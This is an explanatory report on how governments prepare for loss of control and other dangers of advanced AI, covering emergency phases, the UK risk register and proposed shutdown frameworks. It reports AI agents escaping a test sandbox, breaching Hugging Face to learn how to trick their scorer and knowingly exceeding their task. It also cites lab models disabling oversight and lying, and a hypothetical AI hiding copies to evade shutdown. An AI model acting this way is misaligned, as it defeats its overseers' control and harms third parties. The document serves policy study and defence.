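# Government Preparations for the Dangers of Advanced AI, and Public Use and Fear of It

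## What preparing for advanced AI means, and the incidents of 2026

Government preparedness for advanced AI consists of the plans, powers, people and exercises that a state sets up in advance to detect, contain and recover from serious harm by the most capable AI systems. It overlaps with AI regulation, which sets rules for the companies that build and sell AI in the hope of preventing harm, but preparedness assumes that some harm will happen anyway. Governments have long made such plans for floods, epidemics and power cuts, but the work on AI is at an early stage. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes current efforts to make societies resilient to AI harms as uneven and largely untested.

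A common complaint is that people use and enjoy AI without seeing the danger, and that their governments have barely planned for it. The part about use is easy to believe. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by late 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, though in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America fewer than one person in ten probably did. But polls of autumn 2026 already contradict part of the complaint. It also combines three questions that may have different answers and need to be examined separately: what governments have put in place in law, staff and rehearsed procedure; how much the public fears serious harm from AI, and how that compares with what experts expect; and whether use of the technology is outpacing planning for its failures.

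### Terms

Officials, companies and researchers share a vocabulary but use it loosely. The main terms have these meanings:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Frontier AI | The most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the agents that developers build on them |
| AI agent | An AI system that plans and carries out many steps with tools, with little human intervention |
| Loss of control | A situation in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it |
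| Recursive self-improvement | AI systems building more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement |
| Risk register | A government's list of possible emergencies, usually with a rating of each for likelihood and impact |
| Acute risk | A sudden event that needs an emergency response, such as an attack on a power grid |
| Chronic risk | A long-running pressure that makes other harms likelier, such as the steady spread of hacking tools |
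| Incident reporting | A duty or practice of telling an authority about harmful AI events within a set time |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused serious harm but did not |
| Shutdown power | Legal authority for a state to order an operator to switch off an AI system or the computers that run it |
| AI Security Institute | The British government body that tests frontier AI models for dangerous capabilities; until February 2025 its name was the AI Safety Institute |
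| Super intelligence | In the US executive branch, since an executive order of 29 September 2026, the official name for AI in general; elsewhere, AI far more capable than humans |

The last entry can mislead because a US official who speaks of super intelligence may mean an ordinary chatbot. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" in a stricter sense, only for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Emergency planners have reason to prefer the looser sense, since they need to act before a situation becomes irreversible.

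The definition of an incident also matters because it determines what a company would have to report. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, defines an AI incident by its consequences, such as physical injury, disruption to critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property. A reporting duty based on that definition alone would leave out near misses, so the report includes near-miss sharing alongside incident reporting when it assesses a country's arrangements.

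### The four phases of an emergency

Emergency planners divide their work into phases, and a division into prevention, detection, response and recovery suits AI well enough. Prevention makes the event less likely. For example, firms that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, so that a person who has obtained instructions from a chatbot still cannot buy the material. Detection means noticing the event and telling the people who can act on it. A hospital might find that an AI agent has broken into its records and report this within hours to a national authority, which then warns other hospitals. Response means limiting the damage while it is happening. Network operators disconnect the infected systems, and an official with the legal power to do so orders a data centre to switch off the agent. Recovery is slow. The hospital rebuilds its records from offline copies, and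 investigators establish what went wrong.

Bengio and colleagues use four slightly different categories: resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting afterwards. They count early detection as part of absorption and give learning its own heading. Their examples include DNA screening, isolating infected systems and keeping offline backups, all drawn from experience with older hazards. They found little concrete evidence on how well such measures work against AI harms.

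A law that requires companies to test their models is almost entirely a preventive measure. Even with a strict testing law, a government may not have decided which ministry leads when a model does harm, who calls the company, who can order a shutdown, or how to warn hospitals and power companies. It may also never have rehearsed its response. A testing law can supply part of an emergency plan if it also requires developers to report serious incidents, but that part comes from the reporting requirement rather than the testing.

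Relying on tests alone is also risky for a technical reason. Bengio and colleagues found that models can increasingly tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities may go unnoticed until after release. They argue for building up the later phases because they expect preventive measures to fail in some cases.

### The three dangers, and the evidence for them

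Planning for frontier AI focuses mainly on three dangers: AI-assisted cyberattacks, AI help with biological or chemical weapons, and loss of control over AI. Bengio and colleagues assessed the evidence for each in a February 2026 publication, relying on work that had appeared before December 2025. Later events have made one of their findings out of date.

The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. Criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers use AI in their operations, and it is particularly good at finding software vulnerabilities and writing malicious code. In a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models for 80 to 90% of the work in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. It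 is harder to establish whether AI has made attacks more common or more severe overall, because a rise in recorded attacks may reflect better detection, and defenders can use the same tools to find and patch vulnerabilities.

Bengio and colleagues also wrote that nobody had reported a real-world attack that was autonomous from start to finish. Agents lost their place in long sequences of steps and could not recover from simple errors without human help. That was a fair description of 2025 and remained so until July 2026.

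There is good evidence that AI systems have knowledge relevant to making biological and chemical weapons, but much weaker evidence about what a would-be attacker could do with it. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon.

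The direct way to settle the question is an uplift study, in which researchers compare how well people perform a task with an AI system and without one, for example with only the internet. Earlier studies found little or no effect, though some had few or unrepresentative participants. A more recent study found that systems without safeguards helped substantially. Studying real weapons work could break national security laws or international treaties, so researchers substitute harmless tasks that resemble it. Someone who does well on those tasks would still need equipment and controlled materials to make a weapon, and would have to carry out difficult procedures. Specialised design tools for biology are also a worry. A survey of 375 of them found that only 3% had any safeguards.

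Experts disagree more about loss of control than about any other danger of advanced AI. Bengio and colleagues concluded that the systems of late 2025 lacked the abilities needed for it but showed early signs of them. In their account, loss of control requires a system that can undermine human control, tends to use that ability, and has been deployed with enough access to do damage. Most of the evidence comes from laboratories. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Models did not behave this way consistently outside the laboratory, and when they did, they usually failed in basic ways or researchers caught them.

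Some experts think an outcome as extreme as human extinction is plausible. Others expect that AI systems will never acquire the abilities needed to cause it, or that monitoring will catch the dangerous systems in time. Managing the risk could require governments to prepare extensively without knowing how likely it is or when it might arise.

### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was running the agents in an internal test, and no one had told them to break in. The main sources are OpenAI's own technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), both dated 26 August 2026. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI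 models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which collaborated on the inquiry.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It ran the tests in an environment it meant to isolate from the internet, and it had switched off some of the usual safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use in a safeguarded version, and a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. From 8 July, agents running on these models got out onto the public internet, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems. The prototype did most of the damage.

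According to Wijk and colleagues, roughly 1,200 agents were in contact with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate each one. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 server processes at Hugging Face, reached credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. An error in the test had made many agents' tasks impossible, and Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues to how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. They do not seem to have been seeking money or disruption. In their recorded reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but joined it anyway.

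Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before anyone connected it with OpenAI. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools detected a new intrusion by agents into OpenAI's own infrastructure, which staff did not at first link to the news from Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own break-in, and that its investigation had found traces of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably involved, began containment the same day and informed the public on 21 July. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work with that family of research models, but on 29 July it found one more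 version running.

Companies took all of these steps, and a week passed between the end of the attack and the discovery of its source. There had been earlier chances to notice. By 26 May, agents in other runs had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team had seen some of this. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity. Responders traced it to the same kind of cyber test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. It took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were on the internet by another route the next day.

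OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. A duty to report near misses would aim to catch events like those of June and early July, and could have brought them to the attention of an outside authority before the breach.

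The account of who knew what, and when, relies largely on OpenAI's own statements. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on the company's premises and looked mainly at the week from 7 to 13 July. Their review did not cover the incidents in training, the company's own inquiry or its planned remedies, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. They also had to use AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the analysis of over a thousand very long transcripts. Their count of messages is more reliable than their judgement about motive because it comes from the message record. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that a full inquiry into such an incident could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones first so that the public gets the basic facts sooner.

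The breach showed that AI agents can carry out a cyberattack on a company's live systems from start to finish, over several days, with no human directing it. This was still uncertain in February. OpenAI calls the breach the first known case of a collective of agents attacking without authorisation, and expects hostile groups to adopt the approach deliberately. Whether it was a loss of control depends on the definition. The agents acted outside human direction for days without OpenAI knowing. Once its staff understood what was happening, they could switch the models off, so the breach falls well short of the irreversible loss of control that Bengio and colleagues have in mind. OpenAI attributes the breach to a rare confluence of events, though its own chronology of May and June gives some reason to doubt this.

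The case is also relevant to laws about model testing. The harm occurred during a safety test, and the prototype mainly responsible was never going to be released, so a rule that takes effect only at public release would not have applied to it.

Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed similar incidents in tests of their own models, so the weakness is probably not unique to OpenAI's test environment. The problem has also affected a public service in Australia, where an AI agent breached a Medicare portal.

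## What a government plan for loss of control would contain

Private companies discovered the Hugging Face breach, traced it and shut it down. A government that wanted to do part of this work itself, or to step in where a company failed, would need a plan. Researchers have been sketching such plans since at least 2024. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), an early study of whether the US federal government could detect and respond to AI threats, borrowed its approach from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning. Later proposals are more detailed and rest more on reasoning and analogy than on experience, but they give a rough standard for judging what countries have done.

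### Detection, escalation and containment

In July 2025, the American policy research organisation RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, by Somani, Friedman and colleagues. The report defines loss of control as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results.

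Somani and colleagues found that detection of loss of control is weak. Experts do not agree on which abilities would let a system escape control, or on which warning signs matter most. In practice, detection falls to developers, who test models before release and monitor them afterwards. Independent evaluators check only a limited part of this work. Open models make detection harder because anyone can download, modify and run them unobserved. Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They also want governments to share more information and keep track of computing resources.

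The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* is one attempt at such criteria, and it sorts warnings into levels. At Level 5, control mechanisms have fundamentally failed, corrective measures do not work and few options for containment remain. The institute expects most losses of control to be gradual, which would give people time to notice. The July breach only partly supports this. Warning signs went back to May, but the agents took just three days to get from the open internet into Hugging Face.

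Escalation is the decision to treat a technical problem as an emergency and hand it to people with more authority. Companies' safety frameworks handle this differently, and Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They ask developers to write escalation procedures and rehearse them regularly. They also say governments should consider mandatory reporting of risks and incidents, and should give developers' employees a protected way to raise concerns.

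Exercises in 2026 showed how the lack of a threshold can delay a government's response. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members during a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks. The officials spent time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis when they could have been responding to them. They also had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was, because the government had no trustworthy way to check. The scenario involved criminals misusing a model, so it is only indirect evidence about loss of control, but officials would also have to decide whether a loss of control was a national crisis.

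Somani and colleagues consider firewalls, malware detection and similar tools essential for containment but possibly insufficient. Containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem. They ask developers to prepare fast, flexible measures, and governments to help protect model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Their recommendations have no separate heading for recovery.

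### Shutting down infrastructure, and starting it again

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers the part of the emergency that follows detection. It adopts the strict definition of Bengio and colleagues, under which regaining control is either impossible or extremely costly. No response plan can help where regaining control is impossible, so a government can only try to prevent such cases. Gruetzemacher therefore reserves response plans for cases where regaining control is possible but extremely costly, and divides these into two types.

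Loss of control can happen by accident, without any system working against people. For example, many AI agents might interact faster than anyone can supervise them and use up money or electricity before staff can intervene. For these cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that operators install beforehand and can easily reset. Stock exchanges halt trading this way when prices fall steeply, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading leaves its safe range. If the circuit breaker fails, the AI systems should disconnect by default.

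In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system intentionally undermines human control and adapts to whatever people do. Here Gruetzemacher proposes a ladder of increasingly severe measures. Each step needs approval from a higher authority than the last and stays in force until people have verified that the threat is gone. Both types have three classes of response:

| Class | Adversarial: deliberate escalation | Accidental: circuit breakers |
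|---|---|---|
| 0: no serious restriction of infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI | Automatic kill switches, restricted test environments, human checkpoints |
| 1: serious restriction | Cutting networks, denying access to computing power, action with other countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks, emergency control of computing power |
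| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Switching off power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separation of cross-border infrastructure |

Class 2 measures would probably harm billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water, so Gruetzemacher reserves them for an imminent loss of human power over events. Under the proposed rule, a government should move up a class when the damage from the incident roughly matches the damage the measures would do. Taken literally, this would make a government wait until the harm had happened. To act in time, officials would have to estimate future damage, probably with little to base the estimate on.

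Containment stops an AI system from operating freely but may not remove it. Gruetzemacher describes a system that has hidden copies of itself on consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts it once the authorities relax their restrictions. A second step, threat neutralisation, must therefore come before anyone restores the networks. The options include restarting data centres in a restricted diagnostic mode, replacing the hardware, and using another AI system to search for the copies. That AI system is hypothetical, and it might need as much freedom as its target to work.

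Recovery then has to repair the damage from both the AI system and the shutdown. Supply chains depend heavily on digital infrastructure, so losing it for days could break them. For this reason, Gruetzemacher puts much of the effort into building resilience before any incident, for example through spare power capacity and reserves of food and medicine. Leaders who expect their country to survive a shutdown are more likely to order one when they need to. Power stations should also have a physical off switch that people control and software cannot override.

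The framework comes from a single author and nobody has tested it in practice. It describes something close to the July breach as a Class 0 case, in which an agent attacks outside systems from a data centre, and people detect it, stop it and move later tests to a safer environment. The breach also shows how hard it would be to classify a real incident as accidental or adversarial. Hundreds of agents coordinated in a way nobody had designed, which looks accidental, but they also knowingly went beyond their assignment, which looks adversarial. Gruetzemacher accepts that some cases overlap but does not explain how responders would tell the types apart.

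### Where the proposals agree and differ

Somani and colleagues assume that prevention can fail, and so does Gruetzemacher. Both want containment measures in place before an incident, expect containment to become much harder once a system has spread, and call for coordination between countries. They disagree mainly about what counts as an emergency. RAND's broad definition includes incidents that people can still stop easily, while Gruetzemacher's strict one keeps the focus on catastrophes. A plan that used only the strict definition might not take effect until it was too late to stop an incident easily.

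One way around this is to grade incidents. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the research organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control by how severe and persistent they are. A government could then require a phone call for a deviation and keep its emergency powers for the most serious grade.

On 16 October 2026, US agencies set a low threshold for a "control incident" in voluntary practices for companies. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. The practices also define near misses. The July breach would clearly count as a control incident. An attack by an agent that a criminal had hijacked with hidden instructions would not, because the agencies treat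 those actions as instructed. A national plan would have to cover both kinds of attack, since a hospital may not know which kind it faces.

The practices also include a recovery stage. According to the Russian technology site iXBT's *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), organisations should test in advance their procedures for returning to normal operation and record their decisions, including any risks that remain. This advice is for companies and does not cover what the state should do.

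The proposals also differ over who should act. RAND assigns most of the containment work to developers, which makes sense in the first hours, when the developer knows its model best and may be able to switch it off. Gruetzemacher's higher classes of response require control over networks, data centres and electricity that no AI company has. A government plan would need both developer-led containment and these broader responses, and a rule for moving from one to the other.

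### Planning for abilities instead of forecasts

A government also has to weigh loss of control against other dangers. The usual method is to rank risks by likelihood and impact, as the British risk register does, but nobody can estimate the likelihood of an AI catastrophe with much confidence. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) propose a method that doesn't need this estimate, borrowed from defence and homeland security planning. A government works out what it would have to be able to do in many different futures, then gives priority to the abilities that would help in most of them. The researchers tried this in a small pilot in the summer of 2026.

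The team first built a library of scenarios for four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. It described each class along three axes with two positions each. For loss of control, the axes were whether a few actors or many had the AI capability, whether the harm was tangible or intangible, and whether recursive self-improvement had taken place. This gives eight combinations per class, or 32 in all, although the paper gives the number of scenarios as 28 in one place and 29 in another. The method is meant to keep planners from filling the list with whatever worries them at the time. The US emergency agency once planned around 15 national scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism, and its list of required capabilities was also weighted toward terrorism.

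The next step was a list of government capabilities, each consisting of an action and a target, such as "contain" and "computing power". There were 65. For each scenario, a rater puts a capability through three yes/no gates:

- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for it?
- Deployable: could a competent government improvise it in time, without specific preparation?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it, because no realistic substitute exists?

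Two three-point scales then measure how much the capability would help and how much its use would harm others. For example, cutting off computing power is applicable when a model is running on rented machines, but it probably fails the second gate if no law allows officials to give the order. It might score three out of three for effectiveness if the model has no other copies, and two for side effects if other customers lose their service.

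A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability earns a point for each scenario where it applies and is rated at least two for effectiveness and no more than two for side effects. A government worried mainly about the worst cases could count only the most severe scenarios and the capabilities that have no substitute.

In the pilot, loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated, and none of these had a substitute. If that is right, a government with most of these capabilities might still be unable to respond. Existing institutions seemed better prepared for biological and cyber crises, which is plausible because many countries already have public health agencies and teams that respond to cyberattacks. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for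 loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks.

These numbers are weak evidence. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and used no outside panel of experts. The figure of 12 is the highest for any loss-of-control scenario, not a typical figure. When several scenarios fitted the same combination of axes, the team chose the most severe, which probably raised the demands. If no state has ever tried to use a capability, judging whether it has a substitute is also largely guesswork. Mengesha and colleagues call the results illustrative and say a different team would have drawn up different scenarios.

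The pilot is more convincing on coordination. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most decision rules, and the European exercises offer some support, since officials there also asked for agreed thresholds and channels for coordination. But coordination rarely ends a crisis. When the team counted only capabilities that could decide the outcome, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios. Containing a deployed system qualified in 32%, the highest share of any capability.

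### An unreleased model on rented computers

Mengesha and colleagues mention a case that is useful for testing a government's arrangements, in which an unreleased frontier model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Suppose that an engineer at a cloud company looks into an odd account late on a Friday and finds such a model running on it. The customer's details are false. Nobody knows yet whether a thief put the model there or it copied itself, or whether other copies are running elsewhere. Any government with a stake in the case would face four questions:

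1. Who would detect it?
2. Who would take charge?
3. Who could order a shutdown?
4. Who would tell the public?

The first three are close to questions Mengesha and colleagues ask about the same case. The fourth comes from other work on crises, which treats public communication as something to prepare in advance.

The engineer in this case was lucky, because a cloud company normally sees an account and the computing power it uses, and may be unable to recognise a model that nobody has released. The developer could recognise the model, but only if it knew that a copy had left its systems. In July, OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to discover that its own agents were responsible. A government that gets its information only from developers might therefore hear nothing. It would do better to require reports from cloud companies as well, and to have an office that takes calls at any hour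 and has staff who can judge what they hear.

Once the call comes in, the national cyber agency may see an intrusion, the police may see a theft, and an AI institute may see a dangerous model. Each may wait for another to act. Mengesha and colleagues advise governments to choose a lead institution for each type of crisis beforehand, which costs little. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found that the US government's AI plan left questions about authority open. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, suggests giving the state institutes that test AI a formal role in crises and matching funding. These institutes have the expertise and working relationships with developers, but without a formal mandate they can only advise other agencies, not direct them.

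The cloud company could probably close the account on its own authority. Officials would need legal power if the company refused, or if other copies were running with companies unwilling to cut off a paying customer. Wilkinson and colleagues propose emergency powers, subject to judicial limits, that would let a government demand data quickly and impose temporary restrictions under conditions fixed in advance. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* warns that many US state laws, written for floods and enemy attacks, already let a governor suspend regulations and commandeer private property. It recommends that lawmakers restrict the trigger, scope and duration of such powers before an AI emergency occurs. Both proposals would put the conditions in writing before anyone uses the powers.

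Legal power would still not guarantee a shutdown. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point points out that officials would have to find every copy of a system before they could switch it off. Others warn in the same article that a sudden shutdown would disrupt businesses that depend on a model. An unreleased model has no customers, so ordering its shutdown would be much easier than ordering the shutdown of a model that hospitals and banks use every day.

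In July, Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI later announced its own role. A government might have to speak sooner, before it knows the cause. In exercises by Shamir and colleagues, officials found it more useful to give the most exposed organisations specific, practical information than to issue broad warnings or stay silent. Here, that could mean telling other cloud companies what to look for before making a general announcement. Wilkinson and colleagues add that governments should practise explaining a crisis and prepare to identify its cause jointly with allies. They point to COVID-19, when disputes over the virus's origin fed conspiracy theories and made cooperation harder.

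A country can answer all four questions on paper and still be unprepared. A law or plan should name the responsible body, which should have the staff and legal authority to act and should have rehearsed doing so. Rehearsals are feasible even for strange events. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which a simulated committee of the US National Security Council had to recommend a response to an AI crisis called "Robot Insurgency".

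### Agreements drafted before a crisis

A national shutdown power may be useless if the rented computers are abroad. Wilkinson and colleagues think binding international rules on frontier AI are nearly impossible at present, because the United States and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation. A crisis could change that quickly, as the 2007–08 financial crisis did for banking rules, but governments would then have very little time to negotiate. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend drafting "off-the-shelf" agreements now and leaving the final political decision until a crisis makes it possible.

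Wilkinson and colleagues' main example of drafting an agreement in advance is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added a phase-down of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial chemicals, to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. A US-led draft was ready years before governments were willing to adopt it, so the agreement could move relatively quickly once they were. For AI, they want states to settle the core obligations and wording in advance, in separate modules that governments can fit to the crisis they face. Existing bodies would enforce the obligations where possible. The drafts could also contain "red lines", such as using AI to design biological weapons, that would trigger agreed procedures if someone crossed them.

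The comparison with Kigali is limited because its drafters knew which chemicals they wanted to phase out, while the drafters of an AI agreement would be preparing for an event that nobody has seen. Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "second-best" and accept that it guarantees nothing. They also say COVID-19 was large enough to force international cooperation but left few lasting arrangements for it.

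A more general objection is that detailed plans for unknown events give false comfort. Pandemic influenza topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the country had prepared for it, but officials had not anticipated that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. Officials with a detailed plan may stop looking for what it leaves out. An AI plan could fail in the same way if, for example, officials assumed that a runaway system would be confined to a few large data centres.

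The objection is strongest against plans that specify a sequence of events. It is weaker against naming a lead agency, granting a limited shutdown power or keeping a list of people to call, since these would help in many different crises. Mengesha and colleagues argue for planning around capabilities for much the same reason, but capability lists go out of date too. The American planning scenarios from the mid-2000s kept shaping the government's capability list long after the threats had changed. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to revisit their plans when agreed warning signs appear, but their method does not specify when a government should start funding the capabilities it lacks.

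## Britain: the risk register, the AI Security Institute and the measures of autumn 2026

Britain ranks national risks by likelihood and impact, the method that Mengesha and colleagues want governments to supplement. The government publishes enough about its procedure for readers to check how well their criticism applies. Since September 2026 it has also had to decide, in public and fairly quickly, what powers over AI it wants.

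### How the register rates a risk

The government's full assessment, the National Security Risk Assessment, is classified. The latest edition of its public version, the *National Risk Register 2026* (UK Government, 2026), came out on 14 July 2026. Every risk has an owner, usually the department that handles the subject from day to day. According to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), the owner estimates the likelihood and impact of a "reasonable worst-case scenario", and panels of experts under independent chairs review the result. The scenario is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes.

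*A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) sets out two five-point scales. Likelihood runs from 1 (under 0.2%) through 2 (0.2–1%), 3 (1–5%) and 4 (5–25%) to 5 (over 25%). Impact runs from minor to catastrophic and depends on the most severe consequences across seven areas, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, for example, scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. The register contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios.

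According to Mengesha and colleagues, the assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. They rely on an academic article from 2018 and a House of Lords report from 2021, and the official documents of 2026 only partly confirm their account. The two-year window applies to malicious risks such as cyberattacks, because these can change quickly. The window for accidents and natural hazards is five years. A minister gave MPs the same range of two to five years in June, in Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). The guide's description of the method includes no minimum likelihood, and its lowest likelihood band has no lower limit. The government may have dropped the minimum, or may still use it in the classified assessment.

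Even if the floor still applies, the estimates of the people most worried about an AI catastrophe are well above it. Some AI researchers put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at 10% or more. Spread evenly, a 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, roughly 1,000 times the floor. Over five years it is just over 5%, which would put the event in the same box of the register as the unknown pandemic.

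The register's time horizon can still exclude the event, because a danger from systems that nobody has built yet is unlikely to be spread evenly over the years. If the whole 10% fell in years six to ten, the likelihood over the next five years would be zero. The event would fall within the horizon only when it was less than five years away, or less than two if officials treated it as malicious. They might struggle to decide whether it was malicious, since the July breach had features of both an accident and an attack.

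### AI as a chronic risk

The horizon matters less in practice because the government does not score AI on these scales. The register scores acute risks, and the guide gives AI as an example of a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic risks separately, by a different method. The owner of an acute risk must still show how chronic risks could make it worse.

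This arrangement works reasonably well for cyberattacks. The 2026 register added seven risks, according to Defence Online (2026), and several are digital. One is a general failure of digital systems, modelled on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024. Another is an attack on a water company. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes an intruder planting destructive software, the company losing control of its systems, and a recovery that could take several months. The guide describes AI as speeding up such attacks and letting less skilled people launch them. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber agency, has warned the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, which falls inside the window for malicious risks.

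Loss of control has no comparable entry. In reply to a February 2026 parliamentary question about whether the next register would include it, Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, said that the existing register referred to AI as a chronic risk and that loss-of-control scenarios were in a separate AI risk register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The new edition came out five months later, one day after the attack on Hugging Face ended and two days before anyone outside knew about it. The guide to the new edition does not list loss of control among the additions.

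An event missing from the acute list is unlikely to have a Cabinet Office response plan. In an update on its response to the COVID-19 Inquiry, the UK Government says the Cabinet Office has written an internal operational plan for each catastrophic risk. The plans set out the thresholds at which the Cabinet Office takes over the response and who would then do what.

The government can reply that it prepares for consequences that many emergencies share. A hospital that has lost its records needs offline copies whether a criminal gang or a runaway agent deleted them. But such preparation helps mainly in the later phases of an emergency. Stockpiles and backup generators do not help find or stop a runaway agent.

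Britain's pandemic plan did not fit COVID-19. The Cabinet Office now concedes that its worst-case scenario was based on influenza, and planners have since widened it to cover all five routes by which a disease can spread. The register's cyber entries could go wrong in a similar way. The water scenario assumes a malicious intruder, but the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face were apparently looking for clues about a test score.

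The pandemic entry is also a useful model, because planners have scored "disease X" without knowing which pathogen it will be. They could write a similar entry for an AI system outside human control, although they would have only a few months of incidents with AI agents to learn from, compared with centuries of epidemics.

### The National Capabilities Assessment and AI Scenarios 2030

Britain also checks, through the National Capabilities Assessment, whether the government is prepared for the worst-case scenarios in its planning assumptions. According to the Cabinet Office, the 2026 round covered all 23 of the state's response capabilities. For the first time, a dedicated team supported by the Government Office for Science "red-teamed" the assessment, looking for weaknesses as an opponent would. The Cabinet Office says it is acting on the findings but keeps the assessment internal, so outsiders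 cannot tell what the weaknesses were or whether AI came up.

Mengesha and colleagues call this assessment the only current way for Britain to prepare for a sudden AI emergency, because AI is listed as a chronic risk. They add that no body is responsible for working out what each department would have to do in such an emergency. If none of the assessment's scenarios involves an AI system acting by itself, all 23 capabilities could pass and the government would still not know whether it could contain such a system. The Cabinet Office is reviewing the method of the underlying risk assessment, partly so that it can consider several scenarios for each risk, and plans to make changes from 2027.

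On 15 June, the Government Office for Science (2026) published *AI Scenarios 2030*, a broader set of five possible futures that it had developed with the AI Security Institute and the science department. It built them from six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many jobs it displaces, and how far countries cooperate.

| How AI develops by 2030 | Scenario | What happens |
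|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | Slow Burn | Limited adoption; security measures contain most harms |
| Progress slows | Open Frontier | Wider adoption; security measures struggle with many harms |
| Progress continues | Augmented Growth | Labour markets adapt; people stay involved in most tasks |
| Progress continues | Transformation Economy | People drop out of most tasks; profits largely go abroad |
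| Progress takes off | Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks; systems with the wrong goals pose severe risks |

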